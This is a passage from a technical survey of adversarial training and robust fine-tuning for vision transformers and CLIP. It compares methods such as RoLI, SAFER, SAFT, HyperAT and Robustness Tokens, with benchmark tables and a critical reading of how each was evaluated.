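Early attempts often failed. *RobustART* (2021), a large robustness benchmark, reports that a ViT-B/16 did not converge when trained only on PGD images with the strong augmentations that transformers normally receive. A milder version worked, with half the training adversarial and a perturbation budget of 0.5/255.

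Mo and colleagues tested what ViTs need for adversarial training to work on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, and found that pretraining mattered a great deal. A ViT-B with random starting weights reached a robust accuracy of only about 30% on its own training images, so it couldn't fit even those. Ordinary pretraining on ImageNet, without any attacks, raised final robust accuracy by about 16 points on average. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k did slightly worse. This fits with Shao and colleagues' finding that clean pretraining alone doesn't make a model resistant. The pretrained weights are still easy to attack, but they are a much better starting point for adversarial training.

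Gradient clipping mattered just as much. At each update, if the length of the gradient across all the weights exceeds 1, clipping scales it down to 1. Without clipping, ViT-B's gradients exploded at the start of training and its accuracy stayed at 10%, which is chance for ten classes. With clipping, it reached 48.3% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 64.2% on Imagenette. Swin could train without clipping and lost at most one point, and clipping made hardly any difference to convolutional networks. These runs used plain stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, which is high for a transformer and may have contributed to ViT-B's collapse.

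They also proposed two changes to the attack itself, both active only in the first epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images):

- **Attention random dropping** interferes with the attack's gradient. On its way back to the pixels, the gradient can go through an attention step or around it, along the residual connection. The method blocks the route through attention at random. The probability of blocking starts near 1 and falls steadily to 0.
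- **Perturbation random masking** removes the perturbation from randomly chosen patches. The share of patches it clears also falls from 1 to 0.

Blocking attention routes and masking the perturbation on image patches both let the model train on weak attacks first. In a model that classifies from the CLS token, attention is the only link between that token and the patches, so if every attention route is blocked, no gradient reaches the pixels and the perturbation remains random noise. If the perturbation is masked on every patch, only the clean image is left.

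Together, the two methods raised ViT-B's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.1% to 50.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.0% to 69.6% on Imagenette. ConViT-B, a hybrid with a built-in preference for local attention, gained far more, rising from 34.2% to 49.3% on CIFAR-10. Its training had nearly failed without the methods, so their main benefit seems to be in rescuing unstable training. The small differences are less trustworthy because Mo and colleagues chose the warm-up length separately for each model and method and give no error bars. They also didn't compare their methods with the simpler option of starting with a small perturbation budget and raising it, so it isn't clear that the gains depend on targeting attention or patches.

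Debenedetti and colleagues used that simpler option, raising the perturbation budget linearly over the first epochs. With a tiny XCiT on 100 ImageNet classes, a 20-epoch warm-up improved robust accuracy from 30.5% to 34.9%.

### Lighter augmentation

Ordinary training of vision transformers relies on heavy augmentation. MixUp blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another, RandAugment applies random distortions, and Random Erasing blanks out a rectangle. Debenedetti and colleagues tested adversarial training with all sixteen combinations of these four augmentations. On the 100-class subset, clean accuracy was 56.6% and robust accuracy 35.4% with all four, compared with 66.8% and 39.2% when they used only flips, crops and colour changes.

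They then added their changes one at a time on the full ImageNet, at 4/255, using the 26-million-parameter XCiT-S12:

| Recipe | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer recipe | 71.68 | 28.70 |
| plus budget warm-up over 10 epochs | 71.98 | 29.36 |
| plus light augmentation | 71.70 | 38.78 |
| plus ten times the weight decay | 72.34 | 41.78 |

Weight decay pulls all the weights slightly towards zero at every update, which limits overfitting. Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that more weight decay helps because the heavy augmentation is gone. They also suggest that adversarial perturbations already make the task hard, and that adding strong augmentation uses up the network's capacity without improving generalisation. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

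The training recipe also matters for ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network. It collapsed to 0.08% accuracy with its standard recipe but reached 44.4% robust accuracy with the light one, better than XCiT-S12.

Heavy augmentation does not always harm adversarial training, so the 2022 recipe is not a general rule. Mo and colleagues found that CutMix and MixUp helped ViT-B on CIFAR-10, while RandAugment hurt. Wang and colleagues used all three to train a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet for 200 epochs, and it trained well. Augmentation may help once a model sees each image often enough to overfit it, since CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images and 200 epochs is a long run. No experiment here isolates that factor.

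### What the training gains on ImageNet

Ordinarily trained ImageNet models have about 0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The table shows Debenedetti and colleagues' results with their light recipe. All these models started from random weights.

| Model | Clean, ordinary training (%) | Clean, adversarial training (%) | AutoAttack, adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 74.61 | 66.80 | 37.90 |
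| XCiT-S12 | 80.36 | 72.34 | 41.78 |
| XCiT-M12 | 81.71 | 74.04 | 45.24 |
| XCiT-L12 | 82.65 | 73.76 | 47.60 |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) | 79.87 | 71.64 | 44.44 |

The models lose 8 or 9 points of accuracy on clean images and gain about 40 points under attack. The loss can be smaller on an easier task. When the same group adversarially fine-tuned XCiT-S12 on Caltech-101, a small set of object photographs, the model's clean accuracy was only 2.8 points below that of an ordinarily fine-tuned copy.

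Debenedetti and colleagues checked whether gradient masking could explain the gains. Accuracy fell steadily as they increased the perturbation budget, reaching about zero at 16/255. After AutoAttack's two PGD-style attacks, FAB fooled the model on one more image, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, fooled it on no others. If the gradients had been misleading, Square Attack should have fooled the model on more images.

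These models were all trained adversarially from the start, so they don't show what fine-tuning can do for a model that has already had standard training. The next table separates the two cases, using figures from Mo and colleagues and from the comparison in Wang and colleagues. The ViT-B/16 with random starting weights comes from Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*. "Stem" means a few convolutional layers in place of the usual patch embedding. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that this small change significantly affected robustness.

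| Model | Starting weights | Adversarial epochs | Clean (%) | AutoAttack, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ordinary pretraining | 10 | 62.3 | 28.8 |
| ViT-B/16, dropping and masking | ordinary pretraining | 10 | 69.1 | 34.6 |
| Swin-B, dropping and masking | ordinary pretraining | 10 | 74.4 | 38.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B with stem (convolutional) | ordinary pretraining | 250 | 75.2 | 56.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L with stem (convolutional) | ordinary pretraining | 100 | 77.0 | 57.7 |
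| ViT-B/16 | random | 300 | 76.6 | 53.5 |
| Swin-B | random | 300 | 76.2 | 56.2 |
| Swin-L | random | 300 | 78.9 | 59.6 |

A model that starts from ordinary pretrained weights can apparently become about as robust as others of its size. But the fine-tuned models that did so were trained adversarially for 100 to 250 epochs, which takes much more compute than the brief adaptation that makes fine-tuning attractive. After ten adversarial epochs, an ordinarily pretrained ViT-B/16 reached 28.8% robust accuracy, a bit over half of what the same architecture reached after 300 epochs from random weights. The runs also differ in optimiser, augmentation and attack, so the number of epochs may not explain the whole gap.

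### Scaling it up

Wang and colleagues reduced the computation adversarial training needs, making it practical for models with up to a billion parameters. Their method, AdvXL, has a long first stage on downsized images, usually with a single PGD step, and a short second stage on full-size images with three PGD steps. A 112-by-112 image has a quarter as many patches as a 224-by-224 one, which cuts computation by about 75%.

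The second stage is a kind of adversarial fine-tuning. On ImageNet, 20 epochs of it raised a ViT-B/16's clean accuracy from 68.5% to 73.0% and its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 39.3% to 52.5%. It needed about 60% as much computation as the first stage, and using the same amount of computation to extend the first stage gave much worse results. A single PGD step in the first stage worked as well as three, provided the second stage used a stronger attack. Weak adversarial pretraining followed by a short, stronger stage is therefore efficient, but it differs from making an ordinary model robust in a few epochs, because this network was trained on adversarial examples from the beginning.

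For the largest datasets, which have captions but no class labels, Wang and colleagues used CLIP's training objective but kept the text encoder frozen. The attack pushes the image's vector away from that of its own caption and towards those of other captions, and the image encoder is trained to counteract this shift. All models then completed their training on labelled ImageNet pictures. "Images processed" includes repeats in the first stage.

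| Model | Data besides ImageNet | Images processed | Clean (%) | PGD-20, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 256 million | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 256 million | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 256 million | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 789 million | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3 | 68.2 |

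In the ViT-L/16 rows, more varied data raised the score by 1.4 points even when the model processed the same number of images. This is the cleanest comparison in the table because the later rows change both the data and the length of training, and the last row also changes the model. Scale also affected which architecture did better. With ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B/16 by 1.7 points under PGD, but with LAION-400M, ViT-L/16 beat ConvNeXt-L by 3.7.

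AdvXL's largest model, ViT-g/14, reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack. The best earlier model in the comparison, Swin-L, reached 59.6% under the same attack, but AdvXL used about 12 times as much computation. Two years before, XCiT-L12 ranked first with 47.6% on RobustBench, the public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54%, only half a point more than AdvXL, using generated images as extra training data. At 4/255, the attack still succeeds on more than a quarter of ImageNet pictures.

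### Robust overfitting

During adversarial training, accuracy on attacked training images can keep rising while accuracy on attacked test images falls. This is robust overfitting, which *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* documented in convolutional networks in 2020. The network fits the perturbed versions of its training images in ways that don't carry over to new ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on Caltech-256 shows a similar decline, but that training never included attacks, so it didn't optimize for robustness.

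The usual defence is to stop in time. Debenedetti and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under a one-step attack. Mo and colleagues cut the learning rate by a factor of ten at epochs 36 and 38 and stopped at epoch 40. The 2020 study found that robust test accuracy tends to peak soon after the first such cut, so their schedule amounts to early stopping. When they doubled the training to 80 epochs, neither ViT-B nor Swin-B improved, and their robustness may have got slightly worse. (SAFER, a later method, tackles the problem by fine-tuning only selected layers.)

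Larger datasets don't automatically prevent adversarial overfitting. Wu and colleagues saw the training loss oscillate in large runs with synthetic data, which led to adversarial overfitting until they changed the training strategy. A developer has to distinguish overfitting from underfitting, which calls for the opposite remedy. Mo and colleagues' ViT-B without pretraining had low robust accuracy on both training and test images, so stopping earlier would have made it worse.

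### When overfitting does no harm

A model can fit its training set almost perfectly and still do well on new data, which theorists call benign overfitting. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* that this can also happen under adversarial attack in a very simplified transformer.

In their model, an "image" consists of $M$ tokens with $d$ entries each. The first token is one of two fixed vectors, $\mu_+$ or $\mu_-$, depending on the class. These signal vectors have the same length $\lVert\mu\rVert$ and are at right angles. All the other tokens are random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_p$ per entry and carry no information about the class. The attacker may move every token by a distance of up to $\tau$. The network has one attention layer and a fixed linear output, and it starts from small random weights. The strength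 of the signal relative to the noise is

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sigma_p\sqrt{d}}.$$

Under further conditions, chiefly that $d$ is enormous compared with the number of training images $N$, adversarial training drives the loss on attacked training images as low as desired. With high probability, the error on attacked test images is then at most

$$\exp\left(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\left(1-\frac{\tau}{\lVert\mu\rVert}\right)^2\right)=\exp\left(-C\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert-\tau}{\sigma_p}\right)^2\right),$$

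where $C$ is an unspecified constant. The right-hand form, which follows by substituting the definition of SNR, is easier to read. It depends on how much signal is left after the attack, counted in standard deviations of the noise. If the signal is 10 standard deviations long, the exponent is $-100C$ without an attack and $-25C$ when the attacker can remove half of it.

The proof distinguishes three ranges of the budget. Here $d_h$ is the length of the queries and keys.

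| Budget per token | Condition on the data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| up to about $\lVert\mu\rVert/\log d_h$ | $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ above a constant | attention focuses on the signal token, and the bound holds |
| from there to some fraction of $\lVert\mu\rVert$ | $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ above a constant divided by the target training loss | attention stays uniform, training takes $M$ times as long, and the bound holds |
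| $\lVert\mu\rVert$ or more | none | every classifier errs on at least 25% of attacked images |

Under the first condition, halving the signal-to-noise ratio requires four times as many images. At the same signal-to-noise ratio and a target loss of 0.01, the second condition requires about a hundred times as much data as the first, because the network can no longer use attention and can only average its tokens.

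The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, but the setup limits how large a perturbation the guarantee can cover. The two signal vectors are at right angles, so the point halfway between them is $0.71\lVert\mu\rVert$ from each. An attacker with that budget can move both there and make the classes indistinguishable, so the guarantee must end at or before $0.71\lVert\mu\rVert$. With uniform attention it ends much sooner. The signal makes up only one $M$-th of the average, but the attacker can push all $M$ tokens in the same direction and shift the average by the full $\tau$. A short calculation shows that no linear output can withstand this once $\tau$ exceeds $\lVert\mu\rVert/(\sqrt{2}M)$. That limit is about $0.35\lVert\mu\rVert$ for two tokens, and would be less than half a percent of $\lVert\mu\rVert$ for the 197 tokens of ViT-B/16. The bound doesn't show this dependence on $M$ because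 the theorem treats $M$ as a constant.

Zhang and colleagues tested the three budget ranges on artificial data with two tokens. At a budget of $0.02\lVert\mu\rVert$, the training loss went to zero and attention settled on the signal. At $0.1\lVert\mu\rVert$, the loss still went to zero but attention stayed spread out, as predicted. At $0.5\lVert\mu\rVert$, training failed. They link this failure to the 25% result, but that result applies only to budgets of at least $\lVert\mu\rVert$. The $0.35\lVert\mu\rVert$ limit for uniform attention fits the failure better.

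In a further artificial test with 2 to 22 training images, the boundary between success and failure roughly followed a constant value of $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$. In tests on pictures from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet with added Gaussian noise, robust accuracy improved with more images and less noise. A pretrained ViT-Base behaved the same way, though only the query, key and value matrices of its last attention layer were trained. The tests on real pictures support this theory only weakly, because almost any theory of learning would predict that more and cleaner data helps.

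Real vision transformers are far from meeting the theorem's assumptions. They have feed-forward steps, residual connections, layer normalisation and many layers, and the photographs in a class don't all share one identical signal patch. The theorem also requires $d$ to exceed roughly $N^2$ multiplied by other large factors. ViT-B/16 has 768 entries per token and ImageNet has 1.3 million images, so $N^2$ alone is about two billion times larger than $d$. Fine-tuning also starts from pretrained attention that already gives some tokens more weight than others, whereas the proof for larger budgets depends on attention that starts uniform and stays uniform.

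## Can robustness be added by training only a few parameters?

Adversarially fine-tuning a large vision transformer takes a lot of compute and can overfit the attacked training images. Training only a small part of the network might ease both problems, and it would save storage for a developer with many tasks. *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hundred tasks. At four bytes per parameter, a hundred full copies of ViT-B/16 take up about 34 gigabytes, while one frozen copy and a hundred sets of changes, each 1% of the model's size, take up about 0.7 gigabytes.

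Freezing most of the weights reduces computation much less than it reduces the number of trained parameters. The attack still needs gradients computed back through the whole network to the pixels. With ten attack steps per update, freezing weights shortens only the last of eleven passes, the one that updates the weights.

### The same methods from two starting points

*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) compares six ways to fine-tune: training everything, adapters, LoRA, biases only (BitFit), prompts, and linear probing. The prompts were ten trained tokens added to every layer. All six methods trained a new classifier and used the standard adversarial loss with seven-step PGD at 8/255. The starting model was either a ViT-B/16 with ordinary ImageNet pretraining or one adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255. The table gives percent accuracy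 under ten-step PGD at 8/255.

| Part trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary start | CIFAR-10, robust start | Caltech-256, ordinary start | Caltech-256, robust start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 50.45 | 51.62 | 25.91 | 36.68 |
| Adapters | 29.13 | 52.63 | 10.94 | 46.51 |
| LoRA | 47.68 | 56.28 | 1.07 | 45.16 |
| Biases | 31.19 | 52.94 | 16.07 | 47.19 |
| Prompts | 31.40 | 54.25 | 9.89 | 46.79 |
| Classifier only | 0.21 | 35.81 | 0.50 | 48.22 |

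Training all parameters works best on both datasets when starting from an ordinary model, but when starting from a robust model it ranks last on Caltech-256 and second to last on CIFAR-10. The partial methods also did badly on clean images when they started from the ordinary model. Adapters reached 64.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.2% from the robust model. LoRA reached 1% clean accuracy on Caltech-256, so training had failed entirely, rather than producing an accurate but fragile model. More pretraining data didn't fix this, as full adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP reached only 5.3% accuracy under attack on Caltech-256.

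To see how much robustness survives from pretraining, Hua and colleagues also fine-tuned the robust models without attacks. With a Swin-B on Caltech-256, linear probing gave 47.1% robust accuracy and full fine-tuning gave 0.2%. Adding attacks to the fine-tuning raised these to 54.5% and 49.1%. They conclude that linear probing inherits its robustness from pretraining, while full fine-tuning gets about 99% of its robustness from adversarial training. This understates the effect of robust pretraining on full fine-tuning, because full adversarial fine-tuning of an ordinary Swin-B reached only 34.8%, about 14 points less than with the robust one.

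### Training the classifier first

Linear probing preserves robust features but can't adapt them, which hurts its performance on CIFAR-10. To address this, Hua and colleagues proposed robust linear initialisation (RoLI). RoLI first freezes the robust encoder and trains the classifier on attacked images. It then adversarially fine-tunes all or part of the network, starting from that classifier. Kumar and colleagues had already found that training the classifier first helps on shifted data, because gradients from a randomly initialised classifier damage the encoder.

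New adapter and LoRA modules start at zero, so the second stage begins with exactly the model the first produced. Hua and colleagues left prompts out because even a prompt of zeros takes a share of the softmax weights and changes the output. The table averages their Swin-B results over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-256, CUB-200 and Stanford Dogs, again with PGD at 8/255.

| Part trained | Clean, random classifier (%) | PGD, random classifier (%) | Clean, RoLI (%) | PGD, RoLI (%) |
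|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 76.28 | 40.04 | 84.01 | 46.25 |
| Adapters | 77.94 | 42.43 | 80.00 | 43.34 |
| LoRA | 77.68 | 42.17 | 81.39 | 44.37 |
| Biases | 79.07 | 43.74 | 81.09 | 44.20 |

Training only the biases beats training everything by 3.7 points under attack when the classifier is random, but with RoLI, training everything beats the best partial method by about 2 points. Much of the partial methods' advantage seems to have come from protecting the encoder from the random classifier, which a better classifier also does.

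Stanford Dogs accounts for a large part of the average gain. The robust accuracy of full fine-tuning on this dataset rose from 24.8% to 45.6%. But adversarial linear probing alone had already reached 45.5%, with the same clean accuracy, so the second stage added almost nothing. The dataset's images also come from ImageNet, which probably makes it unusually easy for an encoder trained on ImageNet.

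The gains hold up under AutoAttack, which Hua and colleagues ran with full access to the finished model, at 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on the others. Average robust accuracy for full fine-tuning rose from 48.3% to 57.0%. Inherited robustness seems to be tied to the perturbation budget used in pretraining. On Stanford Dogs, linear probing beat adapters at 4/255 (73.5% to 68.5%) but did worse than them at 8/255 (30.9% to 36.3%).

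RoLI takes longer because it requires two rounds of adversarial training. Preparing the classifier with ordinary linear probing is faster, but gave robust accuracy 0.3 to 1.5 points lower than RoLI on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 to 3 points lower on Caltech-256. Training only a few parameters can also lead to overfitting. Adapters with a randomly initialized classifier overfitted on Stanford Dogs, and RoLI largely prevented this.

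### Choosing which layers or weights to train

Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, tackle overfitting more directly. They first run ordinary adversarial training on the whole network, typically for 50 epochs, and only then restrict training to a few layers. SAFER therefore refines a model that is already robust. It chooses the layers by sharpness, meaning how much the adversarial loss can rise when the layer's weights move slightly:

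$$\gamma_i=\sum_{x\in B}\ \max_{\lVert e\rVert_2\le\rho}\left[L_{\mathrm{adv}}(w_i+e,x)-L_{\mathrm{adv}}(w_i,x)\right].$$

Here $w_i$ is the weights of layer $i$, $B$ is a batch of images, $e$ is a change to the weights of length at most $\rho$, and $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the loss on attacked images. For small changes, the loss can rise by roughly $\rho$ times the length of its gradient with respect to $w_i$. If $\rho=0.05$, changing a layer whose gradient has length 4 can raise the loss by about 0.2, while changing one whose gradient has length 0.5 can raise it by about 0.025. A single backward pass gives the scores for all layers.

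Training then goes as follows:

1. Rank the layers and select the sharpest, about 5% of them. For DeiT-Ti, a vision transformer with about 5 million parameters, this means 2 of 36.
2. Freeze the rest and compute a PGD attack on the current model.
3. Move the selected weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss, and compute the gradient there on the same attacked images.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with that gradient. This is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), applied to the selected layers only.
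5. Repeat the ranking every ten epochs.

SAFER takes 298 seconds per epoch with DeiT-Ti, compared with 290 for ordinary adversarial training, so it saves no computation. The next table shows results for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.03, or about 8/255.

| Model and training | Clean (%) | 20-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti, all layers with SAM | 77.12 | 54.45 | 45.12 |
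| DeiT-Ti, random layers | 79.15 | 65.46 | 45.38 |
| DeiT-Ti, SAFER | 82.36 | 68.50 | 50.12 |
| ViT-B, all layers with SAM | 84.45 | 53.63 | 51.84 |
| ViT-B, SAFER | 86.12 | 71.95 | 53.51 |

SAFER's gain for ViT-B is 18 points under PGD but less than 2 under AutoAttack. Updating randomly chosen layers raised DeiT-Ti's result by 11 points under PGD but only 0.3 under AutoAttack, so most of the PGD gain seems to come from a weakness in the attack. Updating fewer layers did little on its own, but choosing the right layers gained DeiT-Ti 5 points under AutoAttack.

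Gopal and colleagues attacked the finished model with full knowledge of its weights, and they argue that gradient masking doesn't explain its robustness. Perturbations made on other models did less damage than direct attacks, and the supplement to *SAFER* reports that 100 PGD steps did no more damage than 20. But extra steps don't help if the loss gives the attack misleading gradients. The supplement also reports about 28% accuracy for DeiT-Ti under FAB, one of AutoAttack's four components. Accuracy under AutoAttack can't be higher than accuracy under FAB for the same threat model, so the 28% under FAB and the 50.12% under AutoAttack can both be correct only if the FAB test used a different norm or budget. The supplement doesn't specify which norm or budget that test used.

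"Sharpness" is also a loose name for the score, because the length of a gradient measures slope, and a layer may have a steep slope simply because it still has a lot to learn. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) interpret nearly the same quantity that way in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*. Their method, SAFT, runs one epoch of adversarial training, adds up the size of each weight's gradient, and picks the top 5% of weights in the attention and feed-forward matrices. It then starts from the ordinary pretrained model and trains only those weights, using whatever adversarial loss the developer prefers. Both methods train the high-gradient parts of the model, although Gopal and colleagues call high-gradient layers prone to overfitting, while Wang, Ding and Wang call high-gradient weights critical for robustness.

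In a fully fine-tuned ViT-B on CIFAR-10, the top 5% of weights received 67.7% of the total gradient. Setting those weights to zero cut accuracy under PGD from 43.6% to 3.7%, while zeroing a random 5% cut it only to 39.5%. Zeroing the top 5% also cut clean accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%, so those weights matter for classifying unperturbed images as well as for robustness.

SAFT trained 3.1 million parameters of ViT-B and beat full adversarial fine-tuning under all four attacks tested, including AutoAttack. It beat LoRA by 3 points on clean images and 2.8 under PGD. On smaller ViT and Swin models, it came close to full fine-tuning. SAFT saves memory because the optimiser tracks only the selected weights, but every update still computes the full gradient. The full fine-tuning baseline may have been easy to beat. Mo and colleagues' fully fine-tuned ViT-B reached 49.1% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10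 at the same budget, while the model in the zeroing experiment got 43.6% under PGD.

### One network that writes the LoRA matrices

In *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models*, Lv, Cao and colleagues (2024) combine several adversarial losses in a method called hyper adversarial tuning (HyperAT). They keep the pretrained weights frozen and train a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. Given identifiers for a loss, a layer and a position within the layer, the hypernetwork outputs the pair of LoRA matrices for that position.

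HyperAT trains on each batch with one of four losses, chosen at random: the standard adversarial loss, TRADES, MART (which gives more weight to images the model gets wrong) or DKL (which uses a reworked KL divergence). At the end, it averages the LoRA matrices for the four losses. A variant, HyperAT+, uses a few attacked training images to learn how much weight to give each loss in each layer. The results below are for ViT-B on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

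| Loss | Clean, all weights (%) | AutoAttack, all weights (%) | Clean, LoRA (%) | AutoAttack, LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 87.22 | 48.55 | 87.87 | 47.25 |
| MART | 83.45 | 47.15 | 82.44 | 47.18 |
| TRADES | 85.70 | 48.09 | 86.37 | 49.07 |
| DKL | 85.11 | 49.21 | 83.45 | 50.40 |
| HyperAT | – | – | 85.54 | 50.29 |
| HyperAT+ | – | – | 85.96 | 50.47 |

HyperAT trains 18.3 million parameters, about a fifth of the model and twice as many as plain LoRA. It does better under AutoAttack than full fine-tuning with any of the four losses, but plain LoRA with DKL comes within 0.1 points of HyperAT+. The hypernetwork adds 2.5 points of clean accuracy over LoRA with DKL. Changing the loss changes LoRA's result by up to 3 points, more than switching between LoRA and full fine-tuning does for any one loss.

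Training on the losses jointly seems to help. When Lv and colleagues averaged separately trained LoRA matrices, robust accuracy was only 46.7%. HyperAT also needs 40 epochs, compared with 160 for four separate runs, though a single adversarial run takes about as much training as HyperAT.

The test attacks run on the merged model and HyperAT keeps nothing secret, so the weakness in the evaluation is again the baseline. On Imagenette, HyperAT+ reached 65.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 60.4% for Lv and colleagues' own full fine-tuning with the standard loss, but Mo and colleagues got 67.0% from full fine-tuning at the same budget. These figures are from the 2024 preprint. The journal version, *Hyper adversarial tuning for boosting adversarial robustness of pretrained large vision transformers* (Lv, Fan and colleagues, 2026), presents the method as a form of meta-learning.

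### Ten secret tokens

The smallest update by far comes from Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*. They freeze the whole DINOv2 encoder and train ten extra tokens that join the image's own tokens at the input. For the base model this is 7,680 numbers. Training maximises

$$\cos\big(f([r,x]),\,f(x)\big)+\cos\big(f([r,x^{\mathrm{adv}}]),\,f(x)\big),$$

where $f$ is the frozen encoder, $r$ the new tokens, $x$ a clean image and $x^{\mathrm{adv}}$ an attacked one. The two terms ask the encoder to produce its original clean features with the tokens present, whether or not the image has been attacked. No labels are needed. Training used 1,600 images and levelled off within 200 steps, which makes it extremely cheap. The table shows ImageNet accuracy, with PGD at 8/255.

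| DINOv2 size | Clean, without / with tokens (%) | PGD, without / with (%) | AutoAttack, without / with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80.0 / 78.5 | 0.0 / 31.9 | 0.5 / 29.5 |
| Base | 83.4 / 83.1 | 0.0 / 50.0 | 0.9 / 46.4 |
| Large | 85.5 / 84.2 | 0.3 / 62.9 | 1.8 / 60.1 |

Pulfer and colleagues computed every attack behind these results, including AutoAttack, on the original encoder without the tokens. The results would be much more surprising if the attacker knew about the tokens. The paper calls the attacks white-box because the attacker knows the encoder's weights, but the attacker doesn't know the complete model. The test therefore measures whether perturbations made for the public encoder still work on a private variant of it. Training also never attacks the model with the tokens in place, so it isn't adversarial fine-tuning in the sense used here.

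Some of the robustness, and possibly nearly all of it, therefore depends on keeping the tokens secret. The best evidence comes from Eskandar and colleagues, who studied prompts trained with the usual adversarial methods. The prompts looked robust when the attack computed its gradients without them, but robust accuracy fell to about 1% when the attack included them. Those prompts were trained to classify images, whereas Robustness Tokens are trained to restore features, so the figure may not apply exactly to the tokens. Pulfer and colleagues concede that an attacker might train similar tokens and use them to build a better attack, but they didn't test this.

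Training a few extra tokens, called prompts, can give a model some robustness. Eskandar and colleagues' method, ADAPT, attacks the prompted model during training and adds the adversarial loss to the ordinary one. It trains prompts in every layer, along with the patch embedding and the classifier, for a total of about 1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning. Robust accuracy was around 40% against an attack with access to the prompts, even though the frozen encoder had no robust pretraining.

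Robustness Tokens may still be useful against an attacker who has only the public encoder. Attacks lowered DINOv2's massive activations and the tokens restored them, although Pulfer and colleagues show this for only one image. An attacker who obtained the tokens could look for a perturbation that they don't correct.

### How much comes from the robust start?

Hua and colleagues' ViT results make it possible to roughly separate the effect of the starting model from that of the update's size. With LoRA, switching from an ordinary to a robust starting model raises accuracy under PGD by 8.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 44 points on Caltech-256. Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA raises it by 4.7 and 8.5 points if the starting model is robust, but lowers it by 2.8 and 25 points if it isn't. So the starting model matters more than the size of the update, especially on Caltech-256, and the smaller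 update helps only when the starting model is robust. Even then, it may help only because the classifier starts out random, given how well full fine-tuning did with RoLI.

On CIFAR-10, LoRA, HyperAT and SAFT can roughly match full adversarial fine-tuning even when they start from an ordinary checkpoint. This is consistent with Hua and colleagues, whose LoRA models also came close there. Any disagreement concerns small datasets. Lv and colleagues and Wang, Ding and Wang used datasets with at least 500 training images per class, while Hua and colleagues trained on 57 per class for Caltech-256. Perhaps a partial update can build robustness only when the training data includes enough attacked examples of each class. But Caltech-256 differs in other ways too, and LoRA's collapse there may partly reflect poor training settings, so running SAFT or HyperAT on it would be a useful test. Until someone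 does, a developer with a few dozen images per class has good reason to look for a robust checkpoint before choosing which parameters to train.

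## Can an encoder be made robust once and reused for many tasks?

Adversarially fine-tuning a general-purpose encoder once and reusing it for every task would take the least work, but this succeeds only partly. Adversarial fine-tuning on one dataset gives CLIP some resistance to the same kind of attack on other datasets and tasks, but the protection is uneven, and accuracy on clean images usually falls. The attacks in this section are l-infinity changes to the whole image, except in the work on robots at the end.

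### Zero-shot classification

CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with those of written class names. Let $\phi$ be the image encoder, $\psi$ the text encoder and $t_k$ the text for class $k$, such as "A photo of a dog". The score of class $k$ for image $x$ is the cosine similarity

$$f_k(x)=\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)),$$

and CLIP predicts the class with the highest score. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the new classes. An attacker who alters only the image can't change the text vectors, so protecting the classifier means protecting the image encoder.

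### Matching labels or matching features

Chengzhi Mao and colleagues proposed TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) in 2022. It is standard adversarial training with CLIP's similarity scores as the logits. For training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ among $K$ classes, it solves

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_i\ \max_{\lVert z_i-x_i\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ -\log\frac{e^{f_{y_i}(z_i)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(z_i)}}.$$

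PGD looks for the altered image $z_i$ that makes the correct text least probable. Training then moves that image's vector towards the correct text and away from the other class texts.

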